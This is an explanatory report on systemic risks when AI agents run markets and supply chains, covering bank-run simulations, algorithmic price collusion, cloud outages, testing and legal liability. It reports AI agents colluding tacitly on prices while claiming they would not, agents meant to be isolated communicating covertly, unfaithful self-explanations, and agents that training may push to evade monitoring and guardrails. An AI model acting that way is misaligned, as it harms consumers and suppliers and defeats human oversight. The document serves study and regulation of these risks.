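Traders disputed how much the program was to blame. Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading. Themis Trading objected that the program sold only 35,000 contracts while prices were falling, 17,000 of them by waiting for buyers to accept its offers. Themis blamed the high-frequency traders for inflating the volume. NBC5 reported that Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, said there was no suggestion that the seller had done anything wrong. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over large orders he had placed that day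 and meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

These explanations are partly compatible, because the selling program could speed up only if volume was inflated, and the fast traders needed a steady supply of contracts to pass around. This didn't require many fast traders. Slides titled *The Flash Crash* count only 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-Mini that day.

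Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog, reprints two lessons from the official report. Automated selling is especially dangerous when the program ignores prices, and high trading volume does not reliably show that there are enough buyers. The second lesson also applies outside finance. For example, if each café's agent sends enquiries to thirty wholesalers, a wholesaler's agent that treats enquiries as demand could buy far too much lettuce.

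### Bank runs among language models

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Language models could in principle notice that everyone will lose if everyone pulls out, but this may not help an agent that expects the others to pull out. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in a set of simulations called FRAIL.

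In the first simulation, 15 agents have money in a bank and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw it. A deposit of 1.00 pays 1.00 if the agent withdraws it, or 1.114 if the agent leaves it in and the bank survives. The bank has only 1.125 in cash. To pay out more, it has to sell long-term assets early, getting 0.85 for assets that would later have been worth 1.131.

If everyone's deposit is 1.00, the bank can survive eight withdrawals. It then has assets that will be worth 7.90, and it owes 7.80. After a ninth withdrawal it has 6.57 and owes 6.68, so it fails, and the six remaining depositors get about 0.82 each. A depositor who had to choose once, between a certain 1.00 and a gamble on 1.114 or 0.82, would do better to withdraw if the chance of failure was above

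(1.114 − 1.00)/(1.114 − 0.82) ≈ 39%

Fear of a run on a bank can be reason enough for depositors to join it, even when the bank could pay everyone if they all stayed.

The second simulation is closer to a supply chain in which growers give a packer time to pay. Eight lenders have claims on one borrower, and the claims fall due in pairs. By the study's figures, the borrower fails at once if both lenders in the first pair demand payment, because that leaves it with assets worth 6.87 and debts of 6.89. In the third simulation, 15 backers try to raise enough money to launch a project.

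Fu and colleagues also tried three kinds of binding commitment. The bank could pay depositors who promised to stay, it could ask them to promise without payment, or the depositors could form a coalition themselves. Borrowers, lenders and backers had similar options. Each figure in the table comes from 35 runs.

| Share of runs that failed | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
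|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debts due in stages | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

In the bank run, coalitions prevented only one more bank failure in 35 runs than unpaid agreements did. The choice of model mattered much more. With coalitions, all nine bank failures occurred in runs with the two GPT models, out of seven models tested. Without commitments, DeepSeek's model saved the bank every time but let the borrower fail every time, so an agent's behavior in one kind of deal may be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

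The high failure rates do not predict how often real firms would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose settings in which cooperation would work but failure was possible. When they gave the bank more cash and better returns in tests with four of the models, it still failed in 17 of 20 runs.

Other parts of the design made runs more likely. The instructions reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of danger, and the agents could not communicate without commitments. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing in every round, and a withdrawal was final. If that probability stayed at 7%, 58% of depositors would leave within 12 rounds, which is enough to make the bank fail about half the time. But a constant low probability explains only part of the result, because the average rose towards 53% as the bank weakened.

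Every run used copies of one model, whereas a real sector would have a mix of models. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in 2025 that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact with those of other companies.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Firms can also fail together because they rely on the same service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and late on 19 October 2025 a fault at its data centres in Virginia disrupted many of these customers. The fault arose in ordinary automation, without any learned agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the fault to two copies of one program interfering with each other.

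Many other AWS services depend on the database DynamoDB. To reach it, they look up its name in a directory of network addresses. One program regularly writes a new plan for the directory, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. AWS runs three copies so that the work can continue if one breaks.

That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but while it was working, another copy finished applying a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy, which was clearing out old plans, deleted the plan the directory was now using. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automation could not repair the damage.

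Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption went on for another twelve. The system that manages AWS's servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When the database came back, the system tried to renew contact with a huge number of servers at once. The renewals took so long that they expired before they finished, which added more work to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart machines to clear the queue.

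New servers then started faster than the network could connect them. Automatic health checks wrongly flagged some working equipment as broken and took it out of service, until engineers switched off that part of the automation. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

A sector run by agents could have the same problem. If an outage stops 10,000 cafés' agents from ordering for two hours, they may all resend their orders when service returns. The wholesalers' agents may then be too slow to answer before the cafés' agents try again. An outage also weakens many supply links at once, which is the kind of shock that pushes the supply-network model past its tipping point.

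A backup can fail to cover the failure that occurs, as it did for AWS's support site. The site moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass a system that checks customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with wrong answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A firm that prepares only for its ordering agent to stop responding would likewise be unprotected if the agent kept placing bad orders.

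### Trading halts

A halt can stop a cascade driven by fast reactions by giving people time to assess the situation. In their slides on the 2010 market fall, SEC and CFTC staff (2010) date the rebound to the exchange's pause in trading. This is only one case, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the pause suited the problem because it gave buyers who were put off by the speed of the fall a chance to return.

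The trigger for a pause has to suit the agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders, in which a fake headline made hundreds of agents sell everything at nearly the same time. The pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 such runs. An automatic freeze that did not wait for a model's response did prevent the crashes, as did guardrails outside the model that strictly limited losses.

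A halt also stops useful trade. Five seconds makes little difference to share traders, but a salad packer loses a day of shelf life for each day without orders. A halt also can't fix a real shortage of lettuce, and shops that expect a halt may rush to order before it starts. Slowing orders down is less disruptive than stopping them, but it still holds up useful trade. While AWS was limiting requests, its customers kept getting refusals for hours after the database was working again.

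### Spare capacity

Spare capacity helps a firm cope with missing inputs and failed services. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though the copies fell out of sync with the data in Virginia. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage started a debate among AWS's customers about running systems in several regions or leaving public clouds.

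Keeping a second region or a third supplier ready costs money every day, and the benefit goes partly to other firms, so large customers or regulators may have to insist on it or help to pay. The backup also has to be independent of what it replaces. Two lettuce suppliers whose agents run in the same data centre may go offline together. Even separate copies can interfere with one another, as AWS's did, so each extra copy adds some risk as well as protection. Finally, the backup has to be large enough. Some of AWS's customers had errors because the equipment still in service could not carry the full load.

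### Early commitments

Binding commitments can prevent a run on a firm that would survive if everybody stayed. They seem to work best when made early. In FRAIL, trials where agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some of that gap probably reflects the models, because an agent inclined to stay will also commit sooner. Agents that could make commitments also had more recent information than the baseline agents, and Fu and colleagues did not test the effects of commitments and information separately.

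Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units when the bank paid for commitments, compared with 11.9 when they formed coalitions. The bank made few offers because the payments it promised counted as debts, which brought it closer to insolvency.

The main risk is to those who commit, because they cannot leave if the firm cannot be saved. Growers who agreed to keep supplying a struggling packer on credit for a month could lose a month's income. They would also need a contract that courts would enforce against every grower's agent, whereas in FRAIL the software blocked withdrawals. The packer would do better to arrange this in a good month, because growers who already suspect trouble will want to be paid in advance.

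## Collusion between agents

Commitments between agents can keep a struggling packer in business, but competing sellers can also coordinate at their customers' expense. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. The competitive level is the price at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price.

Suppose two shops on one street sell milk that costs them £1 a bottle. Each shop has customers who prefer it, but many will switch for a lower price. The profits below come from the demand model used in the best-known experiments on pricing programs, with its prices treated as pounds.

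| Prices | Shop A's daily profit | Shop B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £1.47 (competitive) | £22.30 | £22.30 |
| Both charge £1.92 (monopoly) | £33.80 | £33.80 |
| A charges £1.66, B charges £1.92 | £41.20 | £20.10 |

A single owner of both shops would charge £1.92. At that price the shops together earn £23 a day more than at £1.47, but shoppers lose about £39, because they pay 45p more a bottle and buy 73 bottles instead of 94.

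If B charges £1.92, A can make an extra £7.40 today by cutting its price to £1.66. But if B drops to £1.47 tomorrow and A has to match it, A earns £11.50 less that day than it would have at £1.92. That one day's loss is larger than the gain, so a shop that expects retaliation may not cut its price.

### Two programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude without being instructed to. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the long-run profit to expect from each action in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous period. Each program's table therefore covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. Each program observed both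 firms' previous prices and its own profit, but had no information about demand and could not send messages.

After each period, a program updates one entry in its table:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*π* + *δ* × best *Q*(*s*′))

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the price the program chose, and *π* is the profit it earned. The last term is the highest entry for the new situation, *s*′. In the main experiment, the weight on new evidence, *α*, was 0.15, and the value of a pound next period relative to a pound now, *δ*, was 0.95.

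In the milk example, charging £1.92 for ever is worth 33.8/(1 − 0.95) = £676. Suppose A's table wrongly values a cut to £1.66 at £700. A tries the cut, earns £41.20 and lands in a situation worth only £640, because B now charges less. The entry becomes

0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (41.2 + 0.95 × 640) ≈ 692

Repeated cuts would pull the entry towards £649. Once the entry falls below £676, A stops cutting its price except when it experiments. Meanwhile, B learns which price earns the most after A has undercut it. This works even if neither program represents the concept of punishment.

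The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. In the main experiment, it took about 173,000 periods for the chance of a random choice to fall to one half. Calvano and colleagues let 1,000 pairs run until their strategies settled, and then measured

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain averaged 85%. In the milk example, each shop would make about £32 a day.

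High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both then raised their prices back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4%.

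For prices to stay high, they have to climb back after a cut, because the programs make random cuts while they are learning. If every random cut led to lasting low prices, the programs would soon be stuck at those prices. The threat of retaliation also seems to be what keeps prices high. When the programs put little value on the future (*δ* = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, and much of that 16% could have come from rounding to the 15 available prices.

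### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals.

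Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. An earlier 2020 version of the study estimated that increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted.

The local monopolies are a useful comparison, because software that only predicted demand better should have raised their margins too. The delay is also consistent with programs that need time to learn. But the researchers could not inspect the software, and they may have misclassified some stations. A rise in margins also doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or followed a rule that someone wrote, such as matching the station across the road.

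### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and it could leave notes for its next turn. The prompt set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

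The researchers compared two versions of the prompt. One told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was about 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. Agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more every time the researchers asked, so the reminder seems to have shifted the agents' focus more than it gave them new information.

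Some agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 4p in the milk example. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. These effects are small. The swap also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone would not push prices in opposite directions.

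In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%. Profits were well below GPT-4's near-monopoly level but still far above the competitive level. Even stronger models are now available, so the exact figures may be out of date.

Buyers can collude as well. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed bids up to that value. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often. If supermarkets' buying agents behaved like this, growers would be paid less.

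### How far the results carry over to real markets

Slow learning was the main objection to the Q-learning result. In one typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but much of what a program learns is specific to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The objection largely doesn't apply to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods without special training.

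The number of competing firms also matters. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to test how the number of sellers and several differences between them affect collusion.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
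|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

On these figures, five sellers are enough to bring prices close to the competitive level. Many markets that look large have fewer in practice. A café in Leeds, for example, may have only two or three wholesalers that can deliver lettuce by seven in the morning.

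Critics also objected that the early experiments used identical programs. Mixing programs can lower prices, but the effect depends on how the programs differ. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program lowered them a lot. This fits the German finding, as described by Keppo and colleagues, that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Using diversity to protect against collusion would therefore require different kinds of program, since different sizes of the same kind may not help.

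When Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second, both still charged more than the competitive price. The second agent earned more, so a firm facing a rival with the first prompt would have a reason to use the second. If both firms used the second prompt, prices would fall, but the profit gain would still be about 55%.

The evidence on short-sighted agents is mixed. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, two agents with short horizons priced competitively. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. An instruction that works on one model may not work on another, or when it is worded differently.

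It is harder to settle whether programs collude because they try too few alternatives. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that they do, and that forcing them to explore more moves prices towards the competitive level. If so, high prices are partly a mistake that better programs would correct. Calvano and colleagues found some evidence against this, since profit gains tended to be largest when the programs explored widely and learned slowly. In their main experiment, about half the pairs of programs ended with each making its best possible response to the other, and the rest came close. But the programs rarely had the best response to situations that seldom arose, so more exploration might still have changed their behaviour.

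The most recent test suggests much depends on how a firm sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the reward for undercutting is very large. It paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at roughly the competitive price. Q-learning was not among the seven, and in Calvano and colleagues' version of such a market it kept a profit gain of more than 77%.

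Language-model agents that chose a new price every period from a raw record of past prices, including the rival's, kept prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own results and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first would then cut its price briefly to win some back before raising it again. Both could keep their prices above cost this way without settling on a fixed price, so an investigator who looked only for steady, matching prices would miss this pattern.

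### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. A shop that watches its rival's price and independently decides not to undercut it does not break that rule. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have tolerated such tacit collusion partly because they thought people would rarely manage it. Tacit collusion is also hard to remedy, because a court can hardly order a shop to ignore its rivals' prices.

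Pricing agents make it harder to find an agreement or an intention to collude. A shop owner might ask the model whether it would collude. Fish and colleagues show GPT-4 answering that it would not, yet their GPT-4 agents kept prices high together. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance". In his view, a company cannot claim to take the law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

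The best-known American cases and laws concern software or data that competitors share. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using their private data. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to a settlement that would restrict its use of landlords' recent private data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained competition merely by licensing the same pricing software.

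A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that several firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids firms to use them as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting the recommended prices. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords. Neither law would clearly apply to two supermarkets whose separate agents had each learned from public prices that cutting the price of milk is unprofitable.

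Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data weakened collusion, which they see as support for the RealPage case. But the data in their test were competitors' past prices, which anyone can look up in many markets. Limits on sharing could also make supply chains harder to coordinate, since sharing customer demand lowered costs in the Beer Game. However, if a packer's agent passes what it learns from one supermarket to that supermarket's rivals, the same data could help all the supermarkets keep prices up.

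Agents that can exchange messages might not need to collude tacitly. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, but they cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used other channels to collude. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation turned out to have communicated and acted together, though not to fix prices. If someone had kept the agents' messages about prices, a court would at least have something resembling an agreement to examine.

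Authorities could test the software when agents coordinate only through prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulation of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. They could force a price cut, as in the Q-learning experiment, and see whether the rival's program retaliates. Testing a language-model agent would require more than its prompt and model, because Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depended on the price history an agent saw and how often it acted. Investigators would also need the competitors' agents, since a program that keeps prices high with one rival may compete hard with another.

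## Checking and answering for decisions made by opaque agents

An investigator who tests a pricing agent for collusion knows what to look for, but people discover other faults only after somebody gets hurt. Suppose a packer of bagged salads runs out of its usual dressing. Its purchasing agent orders a substitute that contains sesame and emails the supermarket's agent about "a small recipe change". The supermarket's agent accepts, nobody updates the label, and a customer with a sesame allergy ends up in hospital.

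Opacity makes this fault hard to diagnose. The packer's engineers can't find the reason for the choice in the agent's parameters. If they ask the agent, it will produce a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues point out that such explanations need not be true.

Randomness makes the fault hard to reproduce. Suppose that, on identical inputs, the agent picks the sesame dressing once in 1,000 runs. If the engineers rerun the order 100 times, their chance of seeing the fault even once is

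1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. They would need as many again to check that a repair had worked.

Open-ended inputs make it impossible to list every case in advance. An order form with 20 yes-or-no boxes has about a million possible settings, and a program can try them all. But an agent that reads email can receive any text. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible 50-word emails, and although most are nonsense, there are still too many sensible ones to list.

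### How much testing is enough

Since testers can't try everything, they have to sample. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

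The table shows what this means for a firm whose agent places 2,000 orders a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 2,000 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the last figure to about 4.7 million trials. If the agents in a sector make ten million decisions a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows ten failures a day, so a limit that strict may be reasonable even for salad packing.

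Simulation can get through three million orders much faster, but simulated orders may leave out the surprises that cause real failures. Trials also have to be independent, and all the orders a firm places on one day may rely on the same supplier records. If the main danger is a bad record that spoils a whole day's orders, each day counts as one trial, and four years of trading provides 1,500 trials. Four years without a failure would then show only that fewer than one day in 500 is bad.

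These figures apply to one version of one agent. If ten firms each use one of three versions, the network can have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different combinations. If each firm updates its agent once a month, the network changes every three days on average, so a four-year test would be out of date in its first week. The combinations matter because an agent can behave differently with different partners. In the pricing experiments, programs that had learned to collude lost most of their extra profit when they met new rivals.

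Both agents in the sesame case might also pass if tested separately, because the packer's agent did report the change and accepting small recipe changes is usually sensible. The harm came from the combination of a vague message and a lenient rule. Testing agents one at a time can screen out bad ones, but it can't show that the network they join is safe.

### Human organisations are opaque too

Firms already depend on people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A tired buyer could have made the same mistake with the sesame, and packers don't require new buyers to complete three million trial orders. Organisations manage by having people check one another, but sometimes that fails. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a British bank, with hidden losses of about £827 million. According to an October 2026 opinion piece in Observer, he also ran the office that recorded his own trades,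 and an internal audit had flagged this weakness a year earlier.

Agents differ most from people in speed and number of copies. Managers at Barings had months to act on the audit, but Tomašev and colleagues note that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't oversee them in real time. Speed matters less for salad, because a lorry still takes hours to arrive. But a careless buyer affects one packer, whereas a fault in an agent that 500 packers use could affect 500 ranges of salad before the first customer falls ill. Once somebody found the fault, the vendor could also repair all 500 copies of the agent at once.

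The comparison is closer for explaining decisions, because people also often misreport why they made a choice. Engineers can also put an agent back in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail, which no manager can do with a buyer. If the agent picks the sesame dressing far more often when a supplier's email calls it "equivalent", they have found a useful cause without reading the model's parameters. To do this, they need the original inputs and the same version of the model.

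Reed and colleagues still think agents are harder to predict than employees. An agent imitates reasoning about causes, so it may mistake a correlation for a cause, and its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to spot. A manager can roughly predict the mistakes a tired buyer will make, but can infer little from one agent's failure about whether it or a similar agent will fail that way again.

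Legal responsibility also differs. A buyer can lose a job or, in serious cases, go to prison. In England, an employer is also generally liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer was not careless. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this rule, called vicarious liability, does not extend to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. If a firm replaces a buyer with an agent, an injured person may therefore lose one route to compensation. The firm keeps some duties whoever or whatever does the work, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

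Regulators have been less willing to let firms blame the software. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the output.

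### Who pays for an injury

Several companies had a part in the sesame decision. A developer trained the model, a vendor turned it into a purchasing agent, the packer used the agent, and the supermarket sold the salad. The packer may not have known the model's weaknesses, and Reed and colleagues add that developers don't know how customers will use their models.

In the European Union, the customer may not have to work any of this out. Salad with undeclared sesame is itself a defective product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate an injured person even if the manufacturer was not careless. A supermarket that puts its own name on the salad counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers products that first go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026.

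It also treats software as a product, so the customer could try to claim from the agent's vendor. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect and its causal role are likely, and the court then presumes both unless the vendor rebuts the presumption. The model's developer may also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them.

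The directive suits learned agents in some ways, because courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. But a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may be easier to argue when the agent is opaque.

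Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, and national laws are still uneven. In late summer only three states had finished and five had made no visible progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, though these parties may still withhold trade secrets. Such orders could help when the developer holds the relevant records.

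Italy has gone further with a decree in force since 30 September, which gives people harmed by AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* (2026). The European Commission proposed separate EU-wide AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about bringing them back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

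In England and Wales, the customer can also claim for the defective salad without proving carelessness. A claim over a stand-alone agent would be harder, because the customer would have to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on how existing law applies, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. It concludes that liability without fault applies mainly to AI inside physical products, according to the summary in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

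The taskforce thinks a developer or deploying firm is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The outcome of the sesame case might depend on whether a court considers the foreseeability of a mislabelled allergen, which anyone in the food trade could foresee, or of this agent's odd reading of one email. Mishcon de Reya adds that when several careless parties contribute to one harm, it may be enough to show that each contributed materially. Courts don't have to follow the taskforce's statement. The law may also change, because the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to treat software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year.

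American liability law comes mostly from the states. Most states hold the maker of defective food liable without proof of carelessness, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. Congress has several proposals before it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while Donald Trump remains president.

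### Who pays when the loss is only money

Most coordination failures injure nobody. Suppose a supermarket's agent orders 500 crates of lettuce instead of 50 and then refuses the delivery. The EU directive would not help the grower. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and that it does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business.

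The grower has to rely on the contract, which Freshfields also describes as the main way to divide liability along an AI supply chain in England. US federal law has recognised contracts made by electronic agents since 2000, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party concerned. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law, which is binding only in countries that adopt it. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's deals, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A grower who had only ever sold the supermarket 50 crates might have been expected to query an order for 500.

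The supermarket could try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor, but software contracts often cap what a vendor owes, and the stronger party usually writes such terms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. If supermarkets did the same to growers, the businesses least able to check an agent's work would pay for most of its mistakes.

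### Limits outside the agent

A simple program could have prevented the sesame injury by comparing each bag's ingredients with its label and stopping any bag that didn't match. This check would work whatever the agent's reasons were, which is the great advantage of guardrails when agents are opaque. Guardrails also have stronger evidence than the other proposals. Electricity grids have used fixed limits for years, and budget caps and automatic freezes worked in simulated supply chains and share markets.

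Guardrails stop only the harms somebody thought of, and they need data that a program can check. If the dressing's ingredients exist only in an email, the label check has nothing to compare the label with. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may encourage agents to find ways around monitoring and guardrails, so the check should run on a system the agent cannot alter.

Some American legislators want the government to be able to shut down the largest AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill, still in committee in late November, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If hundreds of food packers ran their agents on one model, shutting it down would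 stop all their orders, much as a cloud outage would, so each packer would need another way to place them.

### Records and identity

The collapse of Barings is reason enough to keep separate records. The piece in Observer argues that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did, and that important actions need a second approver. Engineers could replay the sesame order only if the record included the model's version, everything the agent read, and every message and order it sent.

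The technology for monitoring agents and keeping records is ordinary, but firms have reasons both to use it and to avoid it. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes over AI in England, which makes good records valuable to a firm that has behaved well. Reed and colleagues point out that detailed monitoring also produces evidence against a firm, whereas a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. The EU directive only partly fixes this, because its penalty for withholding evidence covers only evidence a company has, not logs it never kept.

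The EU's AI Act will require users of "high-risk" systems to keep logs, but Mondaq reports that the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone systems until December 2027. An agent that buys salad dressing would probably not count as high-risk anyway. A more encouraging example is ORX, an association through which banks have pooled anonymous records of fraud, system failures and other operational losses since 2002. Its database now holds more than a million events. A packer could learn from a similar pool for agents that a fault it took for a one-off had already happened to thirty others.

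Records are more useful when they show whose agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that another agent can check. A credential might show that an agent acts for a particular packer and may spend up to £5,000. The signed payment mandates in Google's protocol already provide some of this information, which helps settle whom to sue, but they don't show that the agent is competent. A credential should also change whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model, because the old credential describes a different agent.

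### Insurance

Insurance could give firms a reason to adopt all these measures. Insurers made extra login checks a condition of cover against cyberattacks, and companies that wanted to stay insured installed them. A contributor to Observer reports that something similar is starting for agents. Independent auditors check firms against a standard called AIUC-1, and insurers are writing policies based on it. So a market exists, but its existence doesn't yet show that insured agents cause less harm.

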